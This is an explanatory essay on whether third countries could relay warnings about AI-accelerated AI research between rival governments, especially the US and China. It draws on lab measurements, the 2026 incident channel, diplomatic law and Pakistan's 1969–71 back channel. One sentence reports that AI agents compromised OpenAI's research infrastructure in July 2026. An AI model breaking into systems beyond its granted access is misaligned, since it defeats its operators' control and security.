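# Third-party intermediaries for AI acceleration warnings between rival powers

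## What is an AI acceleration warning, and what does an intermediary do?

An intermediary is a third country or international organisation that carries messages between two governments, sometimes because they distrust each other or have no embassies in each other's capitals. Governments have used intermediaries for invitations, prisoner exchanges and warnings of war. Intermediaries may also come to carry a new kind of message, the AI acceleration warning, in which one government (the sender) tells a rival government (the receiver) that AI systems are now doing enough AI research to speed up AI progress markedly.

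### How AI speeds up AI research

AI models improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and researchers find methods that get more out of the same compute. Finding those methods takes skilled labour to think of ideas, write code and read results, as well as compute to run experiments. An AI system that can write the code and run the experiments adds to that labour, and if the work yields a model that is better at research, that model adds still more. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The usual term today is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says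 "We are not there yet."

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more capability from each unit of compute. Suppose compute grows at rate *c* and the multipliers at rate *m*, so that capability grows at *c* + *m*. If capability growth is to double while compute growth stays the same, the multipliers must grow at 2*m* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. Cotra puts this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, but works with 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up,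 or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the current increase in labour is about tenfold, with a wide margin either way, and staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold. A receiver who hears only "twice as fast" could underestimate how much of the work AI must already be doing.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A human had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful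 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The best outside measurement concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data provided by the company and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging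 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had argued in September that people were reading too much into such figures. Handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and recursive self-improvement are separate steps, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Narayanan says that software teams that let AI write nearly all their code ship somewhat faster, but that it remains unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that lies between tasks and is hard to specify. METR's later estimate weakens part of this argument, because METR measured what the models can do and not how much code the company produces, but it does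 not resolve Narayanan's doubts about the later steps. Observers were already divided before these figures appeared. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes how some took the growing use of AI in research as evidence that fully automated AI research was on the way, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

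### A judgement about pace

An AI acceleration warning concerns the pace of AI progress, whereas an incident notification reports that a particular harmful or dangerous AI event has happened. OpenAI's September document contains material for both. In July 2026 the company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A government notifying a rival of this could give a date, an affected system and a remedy. The figure of 3.1 AI workdays per human workday doesn't describe an event like this, so someone has to judge what it means for the pace of progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics.

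Well-informed people can disagree about that judgement even when they share the data. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. If a government waits for agreement on such a point, the warning may be out of date by the time it acts.

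The evidence is also secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that description is right, the material most likely to convince a rival government would also help the rival's laboratories catch up. Even without that material, a warning reveals roughly how fast the sender's best laboratory is moving.

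A receiver can therefore misread the warning in several ways. It can take it as a boast, as some journalists did with Anthropic's publication in June. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, asked whether it was more "marketing hype and bluster". Salvaggio set METR's estimate beside Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A rival government has stronger grounds for suspicion than a reporter. It might hear a threat (we are pulling away, so accept our terms), or suspect a trick to make it slow down, waste money on a race, or reveal how far its own laboratories have got.

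A full warning would have four parts: a claim, evidence, a statement of intentions and a request. In an invented example, the sender claims that models at its leading laboratory now improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, mainly because AI does the research. It offers to show measurements as evidence. It then states that it does not intend to use its lead for a military advantage and is considering a limit on the pace. Finally, it might ask the receiver to look for the same signs at home and send an official to talks within the month. A sender may leave out some of this to protect secrets or save time, but the receiver will then guess at what is missing, and the guess will probably be unfriendly. Intentions are the hardest part to support, because no laboratory measurement can show what a government plans to do.

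### Carrying, vouching and mediating

An intermediary can do three things with such a message. The simplest is carrying, which means passing on the text. A carrier needs access to both governments and the discipline not to alter or leak the message. It doesn't need expertise in AI, because it can deliver all four parts without assessing any of them.

Vouching means adding the intermediary's own word that the text is true. To vouch for the claim, an intermediary must see at least some of the evidence and employ people who can judge it. To vouch for the sender's intentions, it needs something like long dealings with the sender's leaders. METR's work at Anthropic is a fair model of vouching for a claim, although both parties were private bodies. METR saw secret data and published a conclusion, while most of the best evidence stayed hidden. It had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic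 had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Its independence was still questioned. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned" and notes METR's close ties to the industry. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An intermediary state that vouched for a rival's laboratory could expect the same scrutiny from intelligence services.

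An intermediary that mediates proposes terms of its own, mostly about the warning's request. If the receiver refused a joint limit on the pace of development, a mediator might suggest that the two sides first exchange lists of the signs they watch for. Both governments need to trust a mediator on the substance, and unlike a carrier, it becomes a party to the argument.

### Diplomatic forms and their legal basis

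Diplomacy has established names for some of these arrangements. A state provides good offices when it helps bring two other parties into contact but takes no part in the substance of their discussions, so the term best fits carrying a warning. The treaty basis for good offices goes back to the *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, adopted at The Hague, which devoted a separate title of the treaty to good offices and mediation. The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* revised it. The United States, China, Persia and Switzerland were among the states that sent delegates.

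Under Article 3 of the 1907 text, states outside a dispute may offer good offices or mediation on their own initiative, even during a war, and neither party may treat the offer as an unfriendly act. A middle-sized country that volunteered to carry an AI warning would thus have a respectable precedent. Under Article 6, the result is only advice and is never binding. Under Article 7, a state that accepts mediation does not have to interrupt its preparations for war unless it agrees to. By analogy, a receiver that agreed to talk through a third party would not have to pause AI development. Article 8 recommends a more elaborate procedure for grave crises: each side picks a state to speak for it, the two chosen states negotiate, and the rivals stop all direct communication on the subject for up to thirty days, unless they agree on another term. Stopping direct communication would work badly for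 a fast-moving technical matter. The articles also fit loosely because they presuppose a dispute, and a government might send an acceleration warning before any dispute exists.

A protecting power is a state that formally represents another state's interests in a country with which that other state has no diplomatic relations, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran. Under Article 45 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a state that breaks off relations or recalls its mission may entrust its interests to a third state that the host country finds acceptable. Article 46 allows a state to temporarily protect the interests of another that has no representation in the host country, at the unrepresented state's request and with the host's prior consent. In both cases, the state receiving a warning could veto the protecting power. Neither article applies between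 the United States and China while each keeps an embassy in the other's capital. Article 40 obliges third states to protect official messages in transit, including encrypted ones, but not to deliver them.

A back channel is a secret line of communication that bypasses the ordinary diplomatic services and is not based on a treaty. It may run through a third country or directly between two trusted officials. The forms can overlap, because a state that openly offers good offices may also pass secret messages.

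### Why use a third party at all?

The simplest reason to use an intermediary is that two governments have no diplomatic relations and no other way to pass a warning. A direct line may also go unanswered or serve a narrower purpose. The narrower purpose matters for the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Other senders want deniability, because an estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 may turn out to be wrong, and a government can more easily drop a claim it never made under its own name. Domestic politics can also be a reason. Chan and Huamani note that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and a government with that policy might not want to be seen telling a rival that it is alarmed by its own companies' progress.

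The remaining reason is that the sender wants someone the receiver trusts to vouch for the message. This conflicts with deniability. An intermediary will hesitate to vouch for a claim that the sender is ready to disown, and a receiver who learns that the sender is ready to disown it will discount the claim. A sender probably has to choose whether it wants the endorsement or the deniability more.

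There appears to be no publicly known case of a government sending an AI acceleration warning through a third party. The public statements about pace described above come from companies, an evaluator and commentators. A government's message might stay secret for years, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

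## If the United States and China are setting up a direct line, why use a third party?

In 2026 the United States and China, the two governments most likely to need an AI acceleration warning, agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open the US–China incident channel, a direct government line for AI incidents. A third country that offers to carry a warning between them now has to do something a direct line can't.

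### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The last official AI talks had taken place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without them. The subject had a low profile at the summit. Neither government's official account explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By July the two sides were planning AI talks for September, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

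On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two countries agreed within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced the agreement late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, the Chinese government published its own list of results, which its embassy in Sierra Leone reproduces as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages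 on AI, which match closely but not exactly.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | the two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The two governments probably mean the same thing, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But superintelligence ordinarily means AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to set a message aside could argue that today's models aren't superintelligent.

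A larger problem is that neither government defined what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Bessent returned to the subject in a New York speech on November 10. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel was still under development on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that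 nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the direct line. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the line either. As of early December, there is no public sign that it is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to open it.

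### The case for talking directly

The receiver of an acceleration warning will want to know which laboratory the sender means, what its staff measured and over what period. Officials on a direct line can answer in the same conversation. A third country has to relay each question and answer through its foreign ministry. If each message takes a day, three rounds of questions take six days. An estimate of pace will still be current after a week, but a receiver who spends that week guessing may settle on a hostile explanation.

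Direct contact is also more precise. A third-party diplomat with no background in AI could easily confuse a measure of how much work AI does with a measure of how fast the models improve, and translation through a third language makes that mistake more likely. Sending a fixed written text helps, but then the diplomat can't explain it.

Secrecy may be the best argument against using a third party. A warning can reveal information about the sender's laboratories, and relaying it reveals that information to a third government as well. That government may have its own AI programme, or allies who want the information, and its communications give foreign intelligence services another target.

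An intermediary would also be competing with channels other than the incident line. The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, and their leaders met three times between May and November. The two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", in the words of the Chinese government's list. If the incident line fails or turns out to be too narrow, either government can deliver a warning through its ambassador.

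Published advice also leans towards direct contact. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security risks, urged Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it. Xiao wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the two countries to cooperate. These are good reasons to build a direct line, but much weaker evidence that a third party would do any harm once the line exists.

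The Trump administration's opposition to global AI governance supports the same conclusion. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The administration would probably resist giving an international body a part in its exchanges with Beijing, but it might object less to one friendly government delivering a letter.

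### Does "incident" cover a warning about pace?

Most public descriptions of the direct line suggest that it wouldn't cover warnings about AI acceleration. Stan reports that the original American proposal concerned incidents that count as national security threats, and Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. An AI agent breaking into a hospital network fits those descriptions, but an acceleration warning fits them poorly because it is a judgement about the pace of development rather than a report of an incident.

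Some evidence supports a broader reading. Before the summit, officials discussed "early warnings of potential threats", in the wording of Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, and a potential threat may not have caused damage yet. Bessent also said in November that more advanced AI would require work on "new areas of risk management". But neither government has said that it included such warnings in the hotline's terms.

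The dialogue suits the subject better. Its purpose is to exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, and the speed of progress clearly falls within that. But the September texts name only one further exchange, in or by November, and a government that reached an alarming conclusion in January might not want to wait for the next one.

The public terms don't cover an urgent message about the pace of AI development, but using a third party would be a clumsy way to fix that. The two governments could instead amend the channel's rules so that an "incident" includes a marked change in that pace, and agree on a rough threshold. Even without the amendment, a sender could use the line, and the Chinese official who answered would be unlikely to hang up because the subject was wrong. The greater risk is that a duty officer trained to handle cyberattacks would file the message as a technical report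 and nobody senior would see it for days.

### When the other side doesn't answer

A direct line does not help if the other side does not answer. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call. They did not speak until May 14, although their governments had set up a presidential hotline the year before.

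In 1999, Chinese leaders were angry, crowds were protesting outside American diplomatic buildings, and Jiang had reasons not to be seen talking to Clinton. A better telephone would not have helped. A visitor from a third country might have got a hearing sooner, because receiving that visitor would not have looked like a concession to Washington.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Clinton was calling to apologise for an attack, whereas a government that sends an acceleration warning usually hasn't harmed the receiver. The danger is that a warning may be needed during another dispute, such as one over Taiwan, when the receiver is refusing American calls in general. Clinton could also apologise in public while he waited for Jiang, but a government that wants to keep its warning secret can't deliver it that way.

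The new channel may work better than a presidential hotline if mid-level specialists run it, because a specialist can take a message without making a political gesture. Outsiders can't judge whether it will until the two governments disclose who will staff it.

A general breakdown in relations would be a more serious test. But this kind of contact can stop even without one, as official AI talks did for more than two years after May 2024 while both embassies stayed open. Present relations are warm in tone. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. In a dispute like that, either government could suspend the incident channel in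 reprisal, as it might cancel any other meeting.

If the two countries broke off diplomatic relations, they would need protecting powers. This is the only situation in which an intermediary is nearly indispensable, and it is also the least likely.

### Warnings that neither government wants to sign

Both governments have made it harder to warn each other directly because of what they have said about AI risk. Trump dismissed fears of an existential threat from AI as a "sick conspiracy" designed to help China. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" designed to help the United States. ChinaTechNews.com reports both reactions and adds that the rhetoric has since cooled. An American official who told Beijing that AI progress was becoming dangerously fast would still be raising a fear that his own president had recently dismissed as a conspiracy to help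 China.

A Chinese sender would face a different problem. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the sender admitted that China's laboratories were accelerating, Washington would have a new argument for restricting China's access to chips.

Two trusted officials can solve much of this without a third party by meeting privately, but they can't hide from each other who sent the message. A third government can present the warning as its own assessment, saying that its experts believe AI research is speeding up and that it thinks both sides should look into it. Neither Washington nor Beijing then has to make the claim itself. The receiver learns less this way, because it doesn't know whether the assessment rests on secret measurements from a leading laboratory or on newspaper articles. It will probably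 treat the warning as if it were based on newspaper articles.

### Rivals without a line

The September agreement covers only two countries. This is a fairly small limitation for an AI acceleration warning, because the laboratories most likely to reach the threshold are American or Chinese, and each government worries mainly about the other. Still, a sudden jump in American AI could alarm Russia or Iran, and India might want to hear about a jump in China. The US–China texts don't give those governments access to the line.

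Some rival powers need an intermediary more than others. Russia and the United States can talk through their embassies even when relations are bad. The United States and Iran have no diplomatic relations, so any official warning between them has to go through a third party or a private meeting. For such pairs, a third party is the ordinary means of contact, and objections to its speed and secrecy are much weaker because there is no faster or safer line to use instead.

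### What is left for a third party

Between Washington and Beijing, an intermediary is mainly useful as a backup, carrying a message only if the direct line is closed or unanswered. Both governments would have to choose the country in advance and test the arrangement occasionally, because a government that is refusing calls is unlikely to negotiate about who may call instead. The idea of a backup already has some support. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues published their commentary, also has a project called CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient global communications system to keep conflicts from starting or escalating.

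A third country could also confirm a warning that had already arrived directly. Suppose the US Treasury sends Beijing an urgent message about the pace of AI development. Chinese officials may wonder whether the president approved it or whether it comes from one faction, a reasonable doubt given that Bessent has publicly described differences with the Commerce Secretary over chips. They would have less reason for doubt if the White House separately told a third head of government that the message was genuine, and that leader telephoned Xi. The leader would need to know only that the message exists and who authorised it, so the secret figures would stay on the direct line. The call would show that Washington means what it sent, but it would add no evidence that Washington is right about AI.

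A suspicious government can receive a warning clearly over a direct line and still not believe it. The two governments' talk of conspiracies and fearmongering suggests that disbelief is a likelier obstacle to an acceleration warning than the lack of a direct line. To help overcome disbelief, a third party would have to vouch for the claim itself, which a direct line cannot do. But vouching exposes more information than an intermediary's other tasks, so a government that chose direct contact to protect its laboratories' secrets would have to let an outsider see some of them.

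## How did Pakistan carry messages between Washington and Beijing before 1971?

From August 1969 to July 1971, Pakistan's military ruler, Yahya Khan, and his ambassador in Washington, Agha Hilaly, secretly passed messages between the United States and China, which had no diplomatic relations. Premier Zhou Enlai answered for China after consulting Mao Zedong. The messages led to a secret visit to Beijing by Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and then to Nixon's own visit in February 1972. The American government has declassified most of the texts, but Chinese archives were still largely closed when Burr (2002) published a collection of the messages. Historians therefore have to infer much of what Beijing thought of each message from its replies.

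### A vague request

Nixon met Yahya in Lahore on August 1, 1969, during a trip round the world (Nixon Library, *August 1, 1969*), and told him informally that the United States wanted better relations with China. *Memorandum From Lindsey Grant and Hal Saunders*, sent to Kissinger later that month, reports that the Pakistanis believed Nixon wanted them to pass this on to Zhou. Yahya was deciding whether to call in the Chinese ambassador or wait some months until he saw Zhou himself. Grant and Saunders, both on Nixon's staff, didn't know whether Nixon had meant to ask for this, but they thought Yahya's efforts would do no harm. Kissinger wrote on their memo that the subject was to stay inside the White House.

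Grant and Saunders also had to deal with what was probably a false signal, because a talkative friend of both sides can easily sound like a messenger. James Spain, the senior American diplomat in Pakistan at the time, suspected that Air Marshal Nur Khan, a member of Yahya's government who had recently been in China, was delivering a Chinese message when he told Kissinger how much Beijing feared the Soviet Union. But Nur Khan had said he carried no message, and Spain himself had found him "unusually voluble" that evening (Spain 1969, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

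The exchange became more deliberate that autumn. Yahya spoke to the Chinese ambassador, who said that China would like to hear something positive. Kissinger then told Hilaly that the United States would withdraw two destroyers from the Taiwan Strait as a gesture of goodwill, and China released two Americans. Kissinger later admitted that Washington had already decided to withdraw the ships to save money, in a conversation that appears in *Recent Messages Between US and PRC* (1971), a file from his office released by the CIA. The Pakistanis had passed on accurate news of the withdrawal with a misleading explanation that they had no means of checking.

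On December 19, 1969, Kissinger and Hilaly discussed Pakistan's role as a back channel, and Kissinger said the Pakistanis could tell Beijing he valued it. Four days later Hilaly reported that China was willing to resume ambassadorial talks with the United States in Warsaw "without insisting on preconditions", in the words of the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. The talks resumed on January 20, 1970, which was good evidence that Yahya was reporting China's position correctly. In Warsaw the American ambassador offered to send a representative to Beijing, and on February 20 his Chinese counterpart said China would receive one. The two governments had exchanged the essential offer directly. The talks lapsed after American forces invaded Cambodia that spring.

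### From head to head

Nixon returned to the offer on October 25, 1970, when Yahya came to Washington. *Who Invited Whom?* (Rodman, 1971), a chronology that one of Kissinger's aides compiled from the original texts, records their talk. Nixon asked Yahya to tell the Chinese that he would secretly send a senior envoy and would never join Moscow in an arrangement against them. Yahya mentioned that he had once before passed on an American wish for secret links, and that the Chinese had asked whether this meant a hot line like the one to Moscow, when Nixon had meant envoys. The relayed message had left this unclear, and the misunderstanding lasted until Yahya and Nixon met in person.

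Yahya gave Nixon's message to Zhou orally in Beijing. Zhou answered after deliberating for three days, and Hilaly dictated the answer in Kissinger's office on the evening of December 9. Zhou spoke for Mao and Vice Chairman Lin Biao as well as himself. He said that China would welcome an envoy to discuss the removal of American forces from Taiwan, and that this was the first American proposal to come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". Hilaly added Yahya's own impressions: Zhou had neither accepted nor refused on the spot, and the Chinese leaders had avoided harsh criticism of the United States. Pakistan therefore did slightly more than carry messages, because it also gave Washington a witness's opinion of how the Chinese leaders had behaved.

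Kissinger replied on December 16 by handing Hilaly an unsigned note in an envelope. When Hilaly asked what it contained, Kissinger explained it and added things that weren't in it. He suggested a preliminary meeting in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, possibly with himself as the envoy. According to Hilaly's record, he also said that withdrawing American forces from Taiwan, apart from advisers and trainers, would not be difficult. On troops, the note contained only a policy of reducing forces in the region as tensions eased. If Hilaly recorded the conversation accurately, China could have received a considerably bigger offer orally than in writing. Hilaly didn't give Kissinger a copy of his record until the following April, so any mistake in it could have gone uncorrected for four months.

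Zhou's next message was dated April 21, 1971. He wrote that China would receive an envoy in Beijing, and named Kissinger, or even the president himself, as possibilities. He asked Yahya to convey the message verbatim. On April 27 Hilaly telephoned the White House to ask for five minutes with Kissinger, and he delivered the message that evening. The Office of the Historian's *China, January–September 1971* notes that a handwritten copy, apparently Hilaly's, matches the typed one exactly.

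The next day Kissinger sent Nixon's thanks and an unusual request. He asked Yahya to tell Zhou, as Yahya's personal view, that Nixon wanted to handle the negotiations alone and that China should not discuss them with other American politicians. Yahya did so, and Zhou would have taken Washington's request as a friend's advice.

On May 10 Kissinger handed Hilaly a reply in which Nixon accepted the invitation and proposed that Kissinger first meet Zhou in secret, with Yahya arranging the details. Zhou agreed on May 29. Yahya offered an airliner and a cover story, in which Kissinger would be touring the mountains and staying overnight at a presidential guest house. The American ambassador to Pakistan, Joseph Farland, would wait at the guest house to handle telephone calls. Kissinger flew from Pakistan to Beijing for talks from July 9 to 11, and the two governments announced Nixon's visit on July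 15.

The Americans trusted Yahya to carry their letters but didn't want him to hear the negotiation. Kissinger and Farland had considered holding the meeting in Pakistan, but they assumed the host would record it, and Farland preferred to be taped by the Chinese rather than the Pakistanis.

### Who knew, and how each side checked

The White House kept the exchange secret from the State Department, even though Farland worked for the department. Kissinger told Farland to invent a personal reason to come to California for a briefing on May 7, and Farland told the department he had an offer of more than two million dollars for his family's coal holdings. A naval communicator in Karachi then gave him a private link to Kissinger. Farland believed that Hilaly, on the Pakistani side, trusted neither his own staff nor his foreign ministry.

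Such tight secrecy also caused trouble. In early May, Beijing publicly criticised the Nixon administration, and Hilaly, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, ended up explaining the State Department to Beijing on the White House's behalf. He thought the Chinese were reacting to remarks about Taiwan by Secretary of State William Rogers and a State Department spokesman, and he advised Yahya to tell the Chinese ambassador that Nixon had since tried to repair the damage.

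An unsigned note did not prove to either side who had written it. The best guarantee was that Yahya delivered messages in person and would have ruined his standing with both governments by forging one. References to earlier exchanges also helped authenticate the messages. The December note mentioned what the two ambassadors had said in Warsaw, which few outsiders knew, and Zhou's message of May 29 listed by date the three American messages he was answering.

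On January 11, 1971, the Romanian ambassador, Corneliu Bogdan, brought Kissinger a message from Zhou that closely resembled the one Hilaly had dictated in December. Kissinger told Nixon that it "validates" the Pakistani version. Two carriers who don't coordinate can confirm each other's accuracy, but using a second carrier lets another government into the secret.

### Warsaw, Paris and Bucharest

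Washington had several other ways to reach Beijing. The Warsaw talks were direct, but the delegations were large and posed for press photographs. In June 1970 the White House drafted a message to Beijing explaining that such formal meetings were hard to keep completely secret. General Vernon Walters, the American military attaché in Paris, was to read it to the Chinese without handing over the text.

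The Paris channel was more discreet but unreliable. In May 1970 Kissinger tried to use Ernst Winters, an acquaintance who worked with UNESCO and sometimes visited the Chinese embassy in Paris. Winters reported that the chauffeur and a switchboard operator, both inspired by the Cultural Revolution, more or less ran the embassy while the ambassador hardly spoke. Kissinger gave Winters a message and heard nothing back. He later turned to Jean Sainteny, a French friend with contacts at the same embassy. In April 1971 Kissinger's deputy drew up instructions for Walters to let Sainteny read a letter asking for an introduction, take it back, and tell him nothing about the note for the Chinese. According to Burr, Kissinger was about to try this route when Hilaly arrived with Zhou's answer, though Rodman lists the Paris note as sent.

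Romania came closest to matching Pakistan. President Nicolae Ceaușescu discussed China with Nixon on October 26, 1970, the day after Yahya did, and Kissinger promised him that any Chinese answer would stay within the White House. But Ceaușescu sent his vice premier to Beijing instead of going himself, and the answer took 77 days to reach Washington, compared with 45 through Yahya. Romania was also a communist state in the Soviet bloc, and in July 1969 stories in Prague had linked its talks with the Americans to a possible opening to China. Norway's ambassador in Beijing also offered his services in November 1970.

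The documents contain no formal decision to choose Pakistan over the others. Zhou gave the clearest reason in December 1970, when he said China attached importance to the message because Pakistan was its great friend. Nixon also liked Yahya. Once the two sides began planning a secret visit, it also helped that Pakistan bordered China and had an airline that could fly there.

### Days in transit

| Message | Left | Arrived | Days |
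|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's spoken offer and Zhou's reply | October 25, 1970 | December 9, 1970 | 45 (round trip) |
| American note | December 16, 1970 | January 5, 1971 | 20 |
| Zhou's invitation | April 21, 1971 | April 27, 1971 | 6 |
| Nixon's spoken thanks | April 28, 1971 | May 1, 1971 | 3 |
| Nixon's acceptance | May 10, 1971 | May 19, 1971 | 9 |
| Zhou's agreement | May 29, 1971 | June 2, 1971 | 4 |

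The longest delay came after delivery, when Zhou took 106 days to answer the note that reached him on January 5. He explained only that "the situation of the time" had prevented an earlier reply.

How long a message took depended on where Yahya was and whether Hilaly could send it by cable. Hilaly transmitted the spoken thanks of April 28 the same evening, and Yahya saw the Chinese ambassador that Saturday. The written acceptance of May 10 took seven days to reach Yahya in Lahore, probably by courier, and two more to reach the ambassador in Karachi. On May 31, Hilaly brought Kissinger a short summary of Zhou's agreement, and he brought the full text two days later.

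Rodman writes that the Chinese received the May 10 note on May 17, two days before the date Yahya gave Farland. He may have taken the date from Zhou, who referred to American messages of April 29, May 17 and May 22. Those dates fit when the texts reached Yahya, so Rodman probably mistook the day Yahya received the note for the day the Chinese did.

Modern encryption would save only about eight hours per message. Kissinger and Farland estimated that coding a message by hand took about four hours and decoding it another four. The rest of the delay came from couriers and from waiting to see a head of state. A government could now do without the couriers, but if a message gets its authority from the president who delivers it, the sender still has to wait for that president.

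### The price in East Pakistan

On March 25, 1971, while Kissinger was waiting for Zhou's answer, Yahya's army began a campaign of killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Awami League, an East Pakistani party, had won a national majority in the December elections, and Yahya had postponed the opening of parliament. *The Tilt* (Gandhi, 2002), a collection of American documents on the crisis, includes reports from the consulate in Dacca of soldiers shooting students in their rooms and singling out Hindus. The Awami League's leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, put the death toll at about three million. Some ten million people fled to India. On April 6 the consul general, Archer Blood, sent a formal dissent from American policy in which he used the word "genocide". Washington never publicly condemned the killings.

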